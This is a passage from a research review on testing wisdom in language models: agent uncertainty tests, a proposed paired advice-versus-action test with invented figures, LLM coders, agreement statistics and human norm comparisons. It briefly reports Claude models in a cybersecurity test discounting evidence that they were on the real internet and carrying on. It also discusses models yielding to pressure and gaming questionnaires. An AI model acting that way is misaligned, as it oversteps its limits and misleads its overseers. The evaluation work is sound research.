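The researchers then added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence, name unresolved conflicts and report on the three behaviours. On MoNaCo, the share of wrong answers in which GPT-5 admitted uncertainty rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, and Claude Code's rose from 13.9% to 60.8%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%, though the researchers didn't test whether the drop could be due to chance. The instruction told the agents what the test measured, much like a prompt that discloses the Berlin criteria. The models can evidently admit doubt when instructed to, but most users won't know to include such an instruction.

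Ignoring contrary evidence can do more harm than giving a wrong answer. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had actually connected them to the open internet, but the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on.

### Playing a part and looking on

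Sun and colleagues' agents never faced a user who argued back. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, studied how models respond to arguments, using posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't. Eight models judged every reply separately, once while playing the poster and once as an observer predicting the poster's reaction.

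All eight models judged fewer replies persuasive as observers than when they played the poster. The shift was largest in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Its error rates imply that it accepted about 80% of the replies as the poster but expected only about 20% to succeed as an observer. The true figure was 50%. Its overall error rate hardly changed (46% and 47%), so distance didn't improve its judgement as it seems to improve people's reasoning.

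Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the Reddit poster is more inclined to give in because it faces the argument directly. Playing that role isn't the same as defending its own advice, so this is only indirect evidence about conduct. But it is a reason to doubt that a model that advises others to stand firm will do so itself.

### A paired test

A more direct test would give a model the same conflict twice, once as a question and once as a task. The design below is a proposal, and the example and its figures are invented. The question might read:

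> A woman and her brother share the cost of their mother's care home. She believes he has stopped paying and wants to tell the whole family. What should one consider and do?

In the task, the model is Nora's assistant and can read her email and the home's statements and send messages. Nora writes that Tom hasn't paid since June and asks the model to tell the family. But the July statement shows that the home returned a payment from Tom because the reference number was wrong. In an unread email, Tom asks Nora whether the number has changed.

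A researcher can then translate the dimensions of wise reasoning into acts to look for in the log. The last row, on deferring to people who know more, comes from Johnson and colleagues' list.

| Dimension | Advice that earns credit | Act that earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of knowledge | Make sure that he has really stopped paying. | Opens the statements before writing to anyone |
| Others' perspectives | He may see this differently. | Finds Tom's email and tells Nora about it |
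| Change | This may look different in a week. | Revises its draft when the home confirms the mistake |
| Compromise | Talk to him privately first. | Offers Nora a message to Tom alone |
| Deference | Ask the care home. | Asks the home about the returned payment |

Nora then pushes back in one of two ways. In the first version, she only insists that she has checked and wants the email sent. The agent should mention the returned payment again and decline to write that Tom has stopped paying. In the second, she adds that Tom told her yesterday he won't pay any more, and the agent should accept that her complaint is justified. The agent may just be yielding to pressure if it gives way in both versions, and it is being stubborn if it resists in both.

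The test also needs a control version, because without one an agent that questions every request would look wise. In the control, the statements show no payments since June, and Tom says in his email that he has stopped. The agent should check once and write the email, since further questions would only waste Nora's time.

Suppose researchers write 40 such conflicts. The model recommends checking the facts in 36 of the questions but checks them in only 20 of the tasks, including 18 of those 36. It therefore follows its own advice half the time, and the gap between advice and conduct is 16 of 40 conflicts, or 40 percentage points. The results differ between question and task in 20 conflicts, 18 with advice but no action and 2 with action but no advice, so the standard error is √(20 − 16²/40)/40, or about 9 points. The 95% margin is about 18 points, so 40 conflicts are enough to establish a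 gap but not to measure it precisely.

Part of that gap might exist only because the task is harder. Researchers could test this by giving the model everything the agent had read up to the point when it wrote to the family, describing it as another assistant's situation, and asking what that assistant should do. If the model's answer is to tell Nora about the returned payment, but it sends the accusation when it does the job itself, missing information can't be the reason. This would be the closest equivalent to Solomon's paradox in a model.

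Researchers could also try the remedy that worked for people by asking the agent, before it acts, to write down what it would advise another assistant to do. The control version would show whether this improved its judgement or just made it ask more questions. The inbox should contain old newsletters and half-finished conversations, so that the model is less likely to recognise that it is being tested.

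### When good advice is enough

Perhaps none of this matters for a model that only gives advice. A doctor who smokes can still give good advice about smoking, and patients who follow it benefit. Solomon's paradox gives people a reason to seek advice from someone who isn't involved. Grossmann and Kross suggest that anyone choosing advisers for social conflicts should consider whether the advisers' own interests are at stake.

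This is a good argument when the user asks a question, reads the answer and then decides what to do. If Nora only wants to know whether to tell the family, only the quality of the answer matters, and a performance measure such as the Berlin test is the right kind of evidence. The argument fails once the model can send the email itself.

It is also weaker in a long conversation, because giving advice is then a form of conduct. A good adviser asks for missing information and keeps to an unwelcome point when the user objects without good reason. If a model tells Nora to speak to Tom first but drops the suggestion two replies later because she is annoyed, she ends up with bad advice. The Berlin test can't detect this, because the interviewer hardly speaks.

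A model can also be involved in the problem it is asked about. Nora might ask whether a lawyer should review a care contract that the model has already told her is fine. To test whether models judge their own work more leniently, researchers could ask the same question again but say that a different model had approved the contract.

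## Language models as coders of wise reasoning in human texts

Researchers already use language models to judge people's writing, including for wise reasoning, which Grossmann's coders scored by hand. People take the test, and the model only scores it. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Lin, Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this use from tests of a model's own psychology. The distinction matters for wisdom tests because a model that scores human texts well is a cheap and tempting choice for scoring a model's answers too.

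### The work of human coding

*Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how two undergraduates and a graduate student coded 350 Reddit posts from political arguments for intellectual humility and its opposite, intellectual arrogance. They adapted a list of labels from research on religious discussions and coded the first 50 posts together. They then worked in rounds of up to 100 posts, with two people coding each post independently. After each round they calculated their agreement, discussed their disagreements and rewrote definitions where necessary. At the end, all three went through all 350 posts again and agreed on the final labels.

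This took at least 40 hours, or about seven minutes per post. Wisdom transcripts are longer than Reddit posts. In the comparison proposed for the Berlin dilemmas, 20 raters would read 360 texts each. At five minutes a text, that would take 600 hours in total, while a language model could read them all in an afternoon.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose a person and a model each read 100 accounts of conflicts and mark the ones that show intellectual humility. These counts are invented.

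| | Model marks humility | Model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Person marks humility** | 12 | 8 |
| **Person doesn't** | 4 | 76 |

They agree on 88 accounts, but they would agree on many by chance because humility is rare. The person marks 20% of the accounts and the model 16%, so chance agreement is .20 × .16 + .80 × .84, or .704. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

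kappa = (.88 − .704)/(1 − .704) = .59

The F1 score instead treats the person's answers as correct. It combines precision, the share of the model's marks that are right (12/16, or .75), with recall, the share of humble accounts that the model finds (12/20, or .60):

F1 = 2 × .75 × .60/(.75 + .60) = .67

Many papers report a weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each category and gives common categories more weight. Here it is .87, because the model does well on the 80 accounts without humility. A coder that never marked humility would reach 80% agreement and a weighted F1 of .71, though its kappa would be 0.

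An intraclass correlation suits ratings on a scale, because it estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the texts. If a person rates three transcripts 2, 3 and 4 and a model rates them 3, 4 and 5, the version for consistency is 1 but the version for absolute agreement is .67. The model's extra point doesn't affect how people are ranked, but it matters a lot if a researcher is counting how many answers reach the threshold for "wise". Some researchers also have language models assign stages of ego development, a measure of how mature an adult's personality is. A weighted kappa suits these ordered stages better than plain kappa, which treats a miss by one stage as no better than a miss by four.

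In the Reddit study, the human coders' kappa in the last round averaged .63 across the seven labels that the researchers kept. Including the five very rare labels they had dropped would have lowered the average to .39. Kappa was .91 for seeking new information, which can be as simple as asking a genuine question, but .38 for engaging respectfully with other perspectives and .22 for closed-minded absolutism. Coders seem to agree most on qualities that leave an obvious sign in the text, but those signs are also the easiest to produce without having the quality.

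### GPT-4 and the workplace conflicts

The main study of wise reasoning, *Shadows of wisdom* (Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann, 2024), compared several programs with expert human coders on four categories: intellectual humility, perspective-taking, open-mindedness and the search for a compromise. The texts were accounts in which 347 Canadian and American adults reflected on a conflict at work.

GPT-4 coded the accounts zero-shot, with only instructions, and few-shot, with some examples that people had already coded as well. The main alternative, RoB-ELoC, was built on RoBERTa, a much smaller language model with extra training on emotion. RoBERTa turns each account into a list of numbers, and logistic regression, a simple statistical model, predicts the code from those numbers. Because RoBERTa is open, researchers can run it on their own computers instead of sending people's private stories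 to a company.

The models agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time, with F1 scores above .85. The median kappa across the top models was .80. Few-shot GPT-4 and RoB-ELoC did best, though they were somewhat less accurate on humility than on the other categories.

A kappa of .80 is higher than the .61 to .75 that Grossmann's two human coders reached on his newspaper stories, but the comparison is rough because the texts and categories differ and the median leaves out the weaker models. Humility may be harder to code because it has no reliable wording. Someone can say "I don't know what his problem is" to express contempt, while someone else may show humility just by telling the story in a way that leaves room for the colleague's version.

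The results justify using such a coder to compare groups of people who describe similar conflicts. If its mistakes are unrelated to which group a person is in, they will mostly make real differences look smaller. A decision about one person, or about humility specifically, would need a more accurate coder.

### Newer models on a harder task

D'Alonzo and colleagues tested seven models on their set of Reddit posts, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were current in 2025. GPT-4.1 did best at sorting posts into humble, arrogant and neutral, with a weighted F1 of .74, compared with .47 for random guessing. It labeled about 40% of the humble posts and about 40% of the arrogant posts as neutral. When the researchers asked for the detailed labels instead, no model scored above about .5.

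These scores are lower than GPT-4's on the workplace accounts, but that doesn't mean models got worse. People asked to reflect on a conflict show more of their reasoning than people arguing on Reddit, where even the human coders agreed only moderately. If anything, .74 is slightly too high, because the researchers seem to have compared prompts on the same posts they used to measure accuracy.

Some of the advice from the workplace study also did not work on Reddit. Coded examples had helped GPT-4 in the workplace study, but on Reddit they made the models rely too heavily on particular features of the examples, so D'Alonzo and colleagues used none in the final prompt. Showing the model the earlier comments in a thread, which the human coders had read, made its coding worse. These results suggest that a method needs to be checked again on each new kind of text.

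A weighted average can hide poor performance on one category. An earlier attempt in the same project used Perspective API, a tool that rates online comments for qualities such as curiosity and insult, to predict the three categories. The weighted F1 was .67, which looks close to GPT-4.1's, but the F1 for arrogance was only .23.

The researchers then used the GPT-4.1 coder in an experiment where people discussed politics with bots. A nudge towards humility raised the model's humility scores for people's posts, but not people's ratings of their own humility. They suggest that self-image may lag behind behaviour. The nudge may instead have taught people to use phrases the coder scores highly. The coder's accuracy was measured on ordinary Reddit posts, written without a nudge, so the accuracy figures can't rule out this explanation.

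### Word counts and personality scores

Some older programs judge text by counting words and phrases instead of using a language model. *Modeling Wise Decision Making* (Kaman, Sharma and Banerjee, 2025) applied this approach to wisdom. In the study, 100 Indian participants aged 10 to 39 saw 13 stick-figure dilemmas, such as finding a wallet or seeing a child being bullied, and thought aloud about what they would do. A program counted markers of five qualities, including "I think" for reflectiveness and "I might be wrong" for intellectual humility, and divided each count by the length of the answer. It then combined the five qualities into a wisdom score using 21 rules and fuzzy logic, in which an answer can be partly "low" and partly "moderate". Participants also rated how wise their own decisions were, and the program reported these ratings as a separate confidence score.

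The wisdom scores correlated at .22 with the San Diego Wisdom Scale and .20 with Webster's scale, though the 95% interval for the second correlation included zero. Their strongest correlation was with extraversion (−.31), which the test wasn't supposed to measure. That correlation may be negative because outgoing people hedge less when they talk.

The program rated 90 participants low, 10 moderate and nobody high. Kaman and colleagues attribute this to a young sample and deliberately strict rules, but their published formula may be a simpler explanation. Taken literally, it counts humility as "high" only when markers make up more than 68% of the words. A 50-word answer would therefore need at least 35 words of phrases like "I might be wrong", far more than people normally use and more than a wise answer would contain.

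With word counts, anyone can see why a text got its score, but a word list can't distinguish "I think he's lying" from an afterthought that changed the speaker's mind. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* found that language models could match or beat word lists and specially trained models at classifying psychological qualities in four data sets. The choice of categories also matters. Abedin and colleagues (2023) built a predictive model of intellectual humility from terms and other features of text, but D'Alonzo and colleagues point out that it had no explicit definition of arrogance. A program that scores only humility may give a neutral remark and an arrogant one the same low score.

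Personality researchers have gone furthest with zero-shot scoring. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues used commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude to infer people's traits from what they wrote or said in their own words. In another study, which Li and colleagues review, GPT-4 interviewed people about their personalities, and its scores correlated with standard measures at up to .44.

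Agreement between a model's personality scores and a questionnaire is a different kind of evidence from agreement between its wisdom codes and an expert's. Personality scores can match because the model correctly inferred the person's traits, while wisdom codes can match because the model applied the expert's rules to the same words. Wisdom questionnaires correlate only weakly with performance measures, so a close match between a model's wisdom codes and questionnaire scores would be suspicious.

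### Mistaking nonsense for depth

Model judges are known to have a weakness: they can overrate grand language. Research on this tendency began with people. Pennycook and colleagues, in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, studied sentences that are grammatical and sound weighty but have no clear meaning. An invented example is "Stillness is the grammar of infinite becoming." According to Thomas (2026), over 80% of participants found such statements at least somewhat profound, though they rated genuine wise sayings higher. One proposed explanation is that people are initially biased towards accepting statements as meaningful.

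In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and other models to rate the profoundness of mundane, motivational and pseudo-profound statements. The models' ratings of individual statements correlated with people's, but every model except Tk-Instruct rated the pseudo-profound statements as more profound than people did. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't fix this, but showing them rated examples brought their ratings closer to people's. The researchers also found signs that post-training on human preferences made the overestimation worse.

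The correlation and the overrating are compatible because a model can rank three transcripts correctly and still score each one a point too high. A validation study that reported only correlations would miss the overrating.

The models in this study are from 2023 or earlier, and current ones may be less prone to overrating nonsense. Researchers could easily check this by having a model and a group of people rate 50 new nonsense statements, 50 mundane ones and 50 thoughtful ones. If the model overrates only the nonsense, the old bias remains, but if it overrates all three kinds, it probably just tends to give high ratings.

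This may hardly matter for coding workplace conflicts, because people describing a quarrel with their manager rarely say things that sound deep. Chatbots are more likely to do so at the end of a piece of advice.

### Why the same coder can fail on model texts

A kappa of .80 on human accounts measures how well the coder's cues worked on those accounts, but the same cues may mean something else in a model's answer. Suppose a coder marks humility whenever a text contains a phrase such as "I may be wrong", and careful human coders decide which texts are really humble. All the numbers here are invented.

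| | 100 human accounts | 100 model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Really humble | 20 | 20 |
| Humble texts the coder marks | 18 | 20 |
| Other texts the coder marks | 4 | 60 |
| Share it reports as humble | 22% | 80% |
| Kappa | .82 | .12 |

People in this example rarely use the phrase unless they mean it, so the coder appears highly accurate on their texts. The model uses the phrase habitually in most of its answers, so the same coder reports four times as much humility as those answers contain. A researcher who saw only the first column would have good reason to trust the coder.

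Length and polish could mislead a coder in the same way. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports that early essay-scoring programs gave higher marks when someone repeated sentences or whole paragraphs, and that later neural systems still had trouble with length. A wisdom test, unlike many writing exams, isn't meant to measure sophisticated prose, and a model's answer will usually be better written than the transcript of someone talking.

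A coder might also prefer text that resembles its own. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) guarded against this when it used Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini as judges to code models' moral reasoning. No judge scored its own answers, and when the judges disagreed, the researchers used the code less favourable to their hypothesis. They also set thresholds in advance for Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among three or more raters. Gemini failed to code a response 334 times, and the other two judges decided those cases.

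These precautions are sensible, but they can't detect a preference that all the judges share, which may have been the problem in Contreras's study. Three coders that all score answers higher for including "I may be wrong" would agree perfectly on the 60 answers they miscoded.

### Validating a coder for model texts

Validating a model coder properly requires people to score a sample of the answers written by models. They should follow the same rules as for the human comparison group and not know who wrote each answer. Agreement among these human coders sets the benchmark, because a model coder can't be expected to match them much better than they match one another. Researchers should report this agreement separately for each criterion and for human and model texts.

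The sample should be fairly large. With 100 texts and the counts in the first example, a kappa of .59 has a 95% margin of error of about ±.22, and halving that margin takes 400 texts. Researchers should choose the prompt using one set of texts and measure accuracy on another.

If the aim is to compare people with models, the most useful figure is how much the coder favours one of them:

source bias = (coder − people on model texts) − (coder − people on human texts)

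Suppose the coder gives the models' Berlin answers an average of 5.6 where human raters give 4.7, and gives people's answers 3.7 where the raters give 3.5. The coder scores models 0.9 points higher than the raters do and people 0.2 points higher, so its bias toward models is 0.7 points. Its scores would show models ahead of people by 1.9 points, when the raters found a gap of 1.2. Researchers can use the same formula to test whether the coder favors answers from its own developer's models over answers from other developers' models.

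Altering an answer that people have scored can show what the coder responds to. If the coder works, each change has a predictable effect on the score it gives.

| Change to the answer | What should happen to the score |
|---|---|
| Repeat a paragraph in different words | No change |
| Add "I may be wrong" to every paragraph | No change |
| Add a profound-sounding closing line with no content | No change |
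| Rewrite polished prose as hesitant speech | No change |
| Remove the backup plan but keep the cautious phrases | Lower for uncertainty |

Human raters should score the altered answers too, as they may fall for some of the same tricks.

Another check is to compare a model's reasons for its scores with those of human raters. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) points out that little is known about how well automated scorers' reasons match those of human raters, even on essays, where their scores often agree. The model could quote a passage to support each mark, and people could judge whether it does. This would catch some errors, but a model may find a plausible passage after deciding on the mark, so the altered answers are stronger evidence.

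A coder with a known bias can still do most of the scoring. If it scores 5,000 model answers and people score a random 200 of them, the average difference on those 200 can be used to correct the overall average. If the coder's average is 5.6 and human scores average 0.9 lower on the shared answers, the corrected average is 4.7. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, the correction has a standard error of only about 0.07. This method corrects the average but can't identify which individual answers are wise. People would also need to score a new sample whenever the coder or the tested model changed, since a new model may have stopped writing "I may be wrong" and picked up some other habit.

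## Comparing a model's score with human norms

Even when the scoring is accurate, a Berlin average of 3.8 means little by itself. Psychologists interpret such a score by comparing it with the scores of a norm sample, a group of people whose results show what counts as low, ordinary or high.

### From a raw score to a percentile

The usual first step is a standard score, or *z*, which is the number of standard deviations between a score and the average:

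*z* = (score − sample mean)/sample standard deviation

If scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, each *z* corresponds to a percentile, the percentage of people who score lower. A *z* of 0 is the 50th percentile and a *z* of 1 is the 84th. With a large sample, researchers can instead count how many people scored lower.

Both methods assume that the sample represents the people named in the claim, that the new respondent took the same test under the same conditions, and that the raters applied the same standard. Comparing models with people also requires measurement invariance, which studies of personality questionnaires have generally not found.

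### Who the comparison groups are

Publishers of intelligence tests recruit large samples that match a country's population in age, sex and education. None of the wisdom instruments appears to have norms based on such a sample. They have only averages from particular studies, whose samples differ a lot.

| Instrument | Respondents | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego scale, original form | 524 residents of San Diego County, aged 25 to 104 | Random selection from a continuing study of ageing |
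| San Diego scale, short form | 2,093 US residents, aged 20 to 82 | Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks |
| Ardelt's and Webster's scales in Austria | 170 adults, aged 19 to 95 | 47 people nominated as wise, and 123 others, mostly from a random sample of one province |
| Berlin test in Austria | 94 of the same adults | All 47 nominees, and 47 others of similar age and sex |
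| Newspaper stories and letters | 247 adults in Michigan | Random choice of households from a phone book |

Other Berlin samples were also small, with 60 people in Smith and Baltes's study and 125 in the study by Staudinger and colleagues.

The San Diego residents come closest to a local norm sample. But according to UC San Diego's *Researchers Develop New Tool to Assess Individual's Level of Wisdom* (2017), more than three-quarters were non-Latino white and most had some college education. In *Women and Men Differ in Relative Strengths in Wisdom Profiles*, Treichler, Palmer and colleagues (2022) analysed 659 adults from the same project, about 38% of whom had a postgraduate degree. The project recruited participants by dialling random phone numbers, added extra people over 75, and excluded anyone with known dementia or in a nursing home.

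The online sample is the largest but the least useful for this purpose, because Thomas and colleagues don't report an average or standard deviation for either form of the scale. They also dropped 297 people who finished the survey in under 390 seconds, since answers that fast were probably careless. A language model could finish in much less time, so the same rule would exclude it.

### A worked example

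Suppose a model takes the 24-item San Diego scale 100 times and averages 4.50. In the data from Treichler and colleagues, women and men both averaged 3.86, with standard deviations of 0.43 and 0.45. Using 0.44 for both gives

*z* = (4.50 − 3.86)/0.44 = 1.45

which is the 93rd percentile.

The result depends on the comparison group. Here is a score of 4.2 on Ardelt's scale, compared with four groups that took it:

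| Comparison group | Mean (standard deviation) | Percentile of a 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Austrians not nominated as wise | 3.60 (0.39) | 94th |
| San Diego men | 3.56 (0.45) | 92nd |
| San Diego women | 3.69 (0.43) | 88th |
| Austrians nominated as wise | 3.82 (0.41) | 82nd |

Nobody has a good reason to compare a model with men rather than women, or with Austrians rather than Californians.

For the Berlin test, Glück and colleagues report an average of 2.62 and a standard deviation of 1.02 for the 47 Austrians who had not been nominated. A model that averages 3.8 has a *z* of 1.16, which puts it at the 88th percentile. Because the sample is small, the standard error of *z* is about √((1 + *z*²/2)/47), or 0.19, so the 95% interval runs from the 79th to the 94th percentile. The comparison also applies to only one dilemma, about people who look back and realise that they haven't achieved what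 they wanted.

### What can go wrong

The standard deviation in the formula has to come from people. If the model's 100 averages on the San Diego scale had a standard deviation of 0.05, dividing by that would give a *z* of 12.8, which wouldn't show where the model falls among people. Researchers can easily make this mistake when they treat runs as participants. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, the researchers queried both ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 once for each of 240 simulated subjects. The average ratings were close to people's, within 0.62 and 0.44 points on an 11-point scale. But the models' preference for deliberation reached 4.77 standard deviations in one condition, probably because runs of one model vary so little. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026), in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories*, warn that simulated respondents' answers must vary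 as people's do, in addition to producing plausible scores.

Averaging many runs also reduces the effect of luck on the model's score, while each person's score comes from a single attempt. If the model's Berlin answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, a randomly chosen answer from the model would beat a randomly chosen Austrian's about 85% of the time, slightly less than the 88% implied by the model's percentile.

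Self-report scales have a low ceiling. The maximum on the San Diego scale is only 2.6 standard deviations above the average, so models that behave quite differently could all score near the 99th percentile. The normal curve also fits badly near the top. On the items about helping and caring for others, women averaged 4.28 with a standard deviation of 0.49, so a normal curve would put 7% of them above 5, the highest possible score. The Berlin scale has a much higher ceiling, 4.3 standard deviations above the Austrian average.

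Unanswered items can change a percentile even more. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires on personality, morality and related subjects. After repeated attempts, 13% of the items still had no valid answer, ranging from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Suppose a model leaves 38% of the San Diego items unanswered and earns a 5 on all the others. It scores 5.0, above the 99th percentile, if researchers ignore the gaps, but only 4.24, at the 81st percentile, if they count each gap as a neutral 3.

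On performance measures, differences in length and format may favour the model, and its score also depends on the raters. The Austrian raters were students and agreed with one another less than raters in earlier studies. If a new panel were half a point more generous, answers that the Austrian raters would have scored 3.3 would receive 3.8, and the model's percentile would rise from the 75th to the 88th.

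Scoring responses with a model instead of people can shift scores further. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on working with AI, model raters gave documents from one task an average of 13.8 points, while trained human raters gave them 9.6. For documents from another task, the averages were 17.3 from the models and 11.8 from people.

*ActTraitBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares models' personality traits with their behaviour, corrects for such differences by matching ranks. A response at the 70th percentile of the model judge's scores receives a score from around the 70th percentile of a sample of 94 people. This works well when the judge gives too many extreme or middling marks. But if the judge has scored only models, the typical model will automatically score near the human median, so the method can't show whether models score higher than people.

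### The case against human tests

Better samples and raters would fix many of these problems, but some researchers think the comparison itself is a mistake. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, say it is like putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean it was dead.

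They argue that a psychological test depends on the population it was developed for. Its designers start with a theory about people, write items to fit it, and use people's answers to decide which items to keep and how to score them. A language model doesn't belong to that population, so its score may not predict the same things a person's score would. The trait may not apply to a model either, because the theory describes regularities in the lives of people with bodies and societies.

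They also argue that these studies can rarely disprove the claim that a model has a human-like trait. If a model's average differs from people's, researchers can say that it has a different personality. If the averages match, there may be a much simpler explanation, such as the model giving every item the same answer. Average scores on one Big Five questionnaire range from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale, close to the midpoint. When half the items are reverse-keyed, a model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on one half and 2 on the other, for an average of 3.

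Ardelt's wisdom scale has the same weakness. A program that always chose the second-lowest level of agreement would earn 4 points on each of the 31 reverse-keyed items and 2 on each of the other eight:

(31 × 4 + 8 × 2)/39 = 3.59

The Austrians who had not been nominated averaged 3.60. The program would therefore look like an ordinary Austrian, although it never read the questions.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared questionnaire profiles of eight models with profiles based on how likely the models were to give particular responses to scenarios. Long and short versions of the same questionnaire agreed well, with average rank correlations of .74 for values and .77 for personality, but the questionnaires' correlations with the scenario profiles were only .11 to .31.

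Sühr and colleagues would rather develop tests of traits that distinguish models from one another, as Contreras tried to do with items about refusals and disclaimers. But comparing models by percentile would also require a norm sample, and what that sample should contain isn't clear. One leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them built from the same few models. Sühr and colleagues leave open whether a model should count as one individual or as a whole population.

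### Reading the score as task performance

The strongest reply is that people and models can do the same task, and their results can be compared even if they don't share a trait. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) mixed exam essays by eight models with those of 42 Thai law students, without revealing which were which. The models averaged 13.12 out of 30 and the students 12.04. The two best models scored 20, one point below the best student. These marks are informative about the essays whether or not a model has anything like a lawyer's mind.

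These comparisons are informative only about those essays, though. The models matched or beat the students on two of the three questions but had the most difficulty with the third, because it required them to distinguish a partnership's internal management from its liability to outsiders. Five of the eight models scored at or below the median student, even though the models' average was higher. Sühr and colleagues accept that such comparisons can reveal capabilities, but warn that an advantage on one task may disappear on another. They also worry about how the public interprets the results. After years of headlines about chatbots passing bar exams, a judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that AI had invented.

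This reply works for the Berlin dilemmas and the advice-column letters if researchers word the result narrowly. The statement "The model's answers to this dilemma scored higher than 88% of the Austrians' answers" can be true as it stands, but to claim that the model is wiser than 88% of Austrians, researchers need evidence that the model's score predicts what a person's score predicts.

The reply doesn't work for self-report scales. A model that marks "agree" next to a statement that it remains calm under pressure hasn't performed a task that shows calmness. It has only filled in a questionnaire, and models have learned a great deal about how people do that.

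### A respondent that can estimate the norm

In a 2026 study in the journal *iScience*, Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy had GPT-4 write two personality questionnaires, one based on the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, and the other on an astrology textbook. GPT-4 then predicted the average answer to each item before 600 people took the questionnaires. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*, the predictions correlated with the real averages at .71 for the DSM-5 items and .85 for the astrology items. GPT-4 also predicted how answers to different items would correlate, with accuracies of .74 and .69. Monsa told The Jerusalem Post that the questionnaires weren't on the internet, so GPT-4 couldn't have looked up the averages.

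The astrology items didn't form the groups that the textbook implied, yet GPT-4 predicted their averages better than those of the clinical items. A model can evidently predict how people will answer a questionnaire even when it doesn't measure what it is supposed to.

The correlations would be the same if every prediction had been half a point too high. The researchers asked for predictions, so the study isn't evidence that models use this knowledge when they describe themselves. But it does suggest that a model could get a near-average score by reporting what people usually say.

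Models can also identify which answers people admire. When Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 100 adjectives for social desirability, the ratings closely followed human norms. Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, found that models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus predicted these correlations better than most laypeople and academic experts. A model with all this knowledge could choose answers that fit together well and produce a believable score at almost any percentile, such as slightly wiser than average. People also fake answers to questionnaires, but few could target a score so precisely.

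One check is to write new items, ask a model to predict the average human rating of each, and have it rate itself on them in separate conversations. Some items should describe experiences common in people but impossible for a program, such as having learned from a parent's illness. If the self-ratings follow the predicted averages even on these items, the score mostly reflects what the model has learned about people.

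Knowing the norm helps a model much less on the Berlin test, because a model that knows the average score is 2.62 still has to write an answer good enough to score higher.

### Recruiting a new comparison group

For performance measures, the best solution is a new human comparison group like the one proposed for the Berlin dilemmas. The group answers the same prompts as the model, and raters score both sets of answers in the same batch without knowing which came from the model.

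Researchers need a fairly large human comparison group to report a model's score as a percentile. For a model at about the 88th percentile, the 95% interval runs from roughly the 81st to the 94th with 60 people, and from the 85th to the 92nd with 200. With fewer people, it is better to report the human and model averages, the difference between them and the spread of the human scores.

Researchers can also track changes in rating standards by having every new panel score the same 30 older answers. If the new panel rates these 0.4 points higher than the previous one did, subtracting 0.4 from its other scores makes the two panels' scores roughly comparable. The 30 answers should be kept offline. They should include weak, average and strong ones, because a panel may be generous only at one end of the scale.

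The comparison group should depend on the claim. A developer who wants to show that a chatbot gives good advice should compare it with the people its users would otherwise ask, such as friends or counsellors. The clinical psychologists in the Berlin studies averaged 3.8, so a model at the 88th percentile of ordinary Austrians might be no better than the average psychologist. This comparison is rough because different raters scored the two groups.

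## Testing in different languages and cultures

Most of the human scores available for comparison come from the United States, Austria and Germany, but people ask chatbots for advice in dozens of languages. A model that does well in English may do worse in Japanese. People in different places may also disagree about which advice is wise.

### Japan and the United States

The evidence that age matters less for wise reasoning in Japan comes from *Aging and wisdom*, a 2012 article by Grossmann, Mayumi Karasawa and colleagues. They interviewed random samples of 186 adults in Tokyo and 225 in Michigan, aged 25 to 75, about newspaper stories and advice-column letters. Everyone read and answered in their own language.

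Among the Americans, age correlated with wise reasoning at .53 for the newspaper stories and .24 for the letters. Among the Japanese, the correlations were −.01 and −.06. On the newspaper stories, younger and middle-aged Japanese outscored Americans of the same age, but older Americans outscored older Japanese. On the letters, Japanese people of all ages outscored Americans, though the gap was smaller among older people.

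The researchers suggest that Japanese people learn early to prevent conflicts, while Americans have more conflicts and keep learning from them. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how many conflicts each participant had experienced.

Americans scored higher than Japanese participants on one dimension, even though their overall scores were lower. They predicted a resolution to the letters more often, by about 0.6 standard deviations. The researchers conclude that an explicit focus on resolution may not be part of wisdom everywhere. The size of a country's lead therefore depends partly on which dimensions the researchers count.

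### What people in twelve countries consider wise

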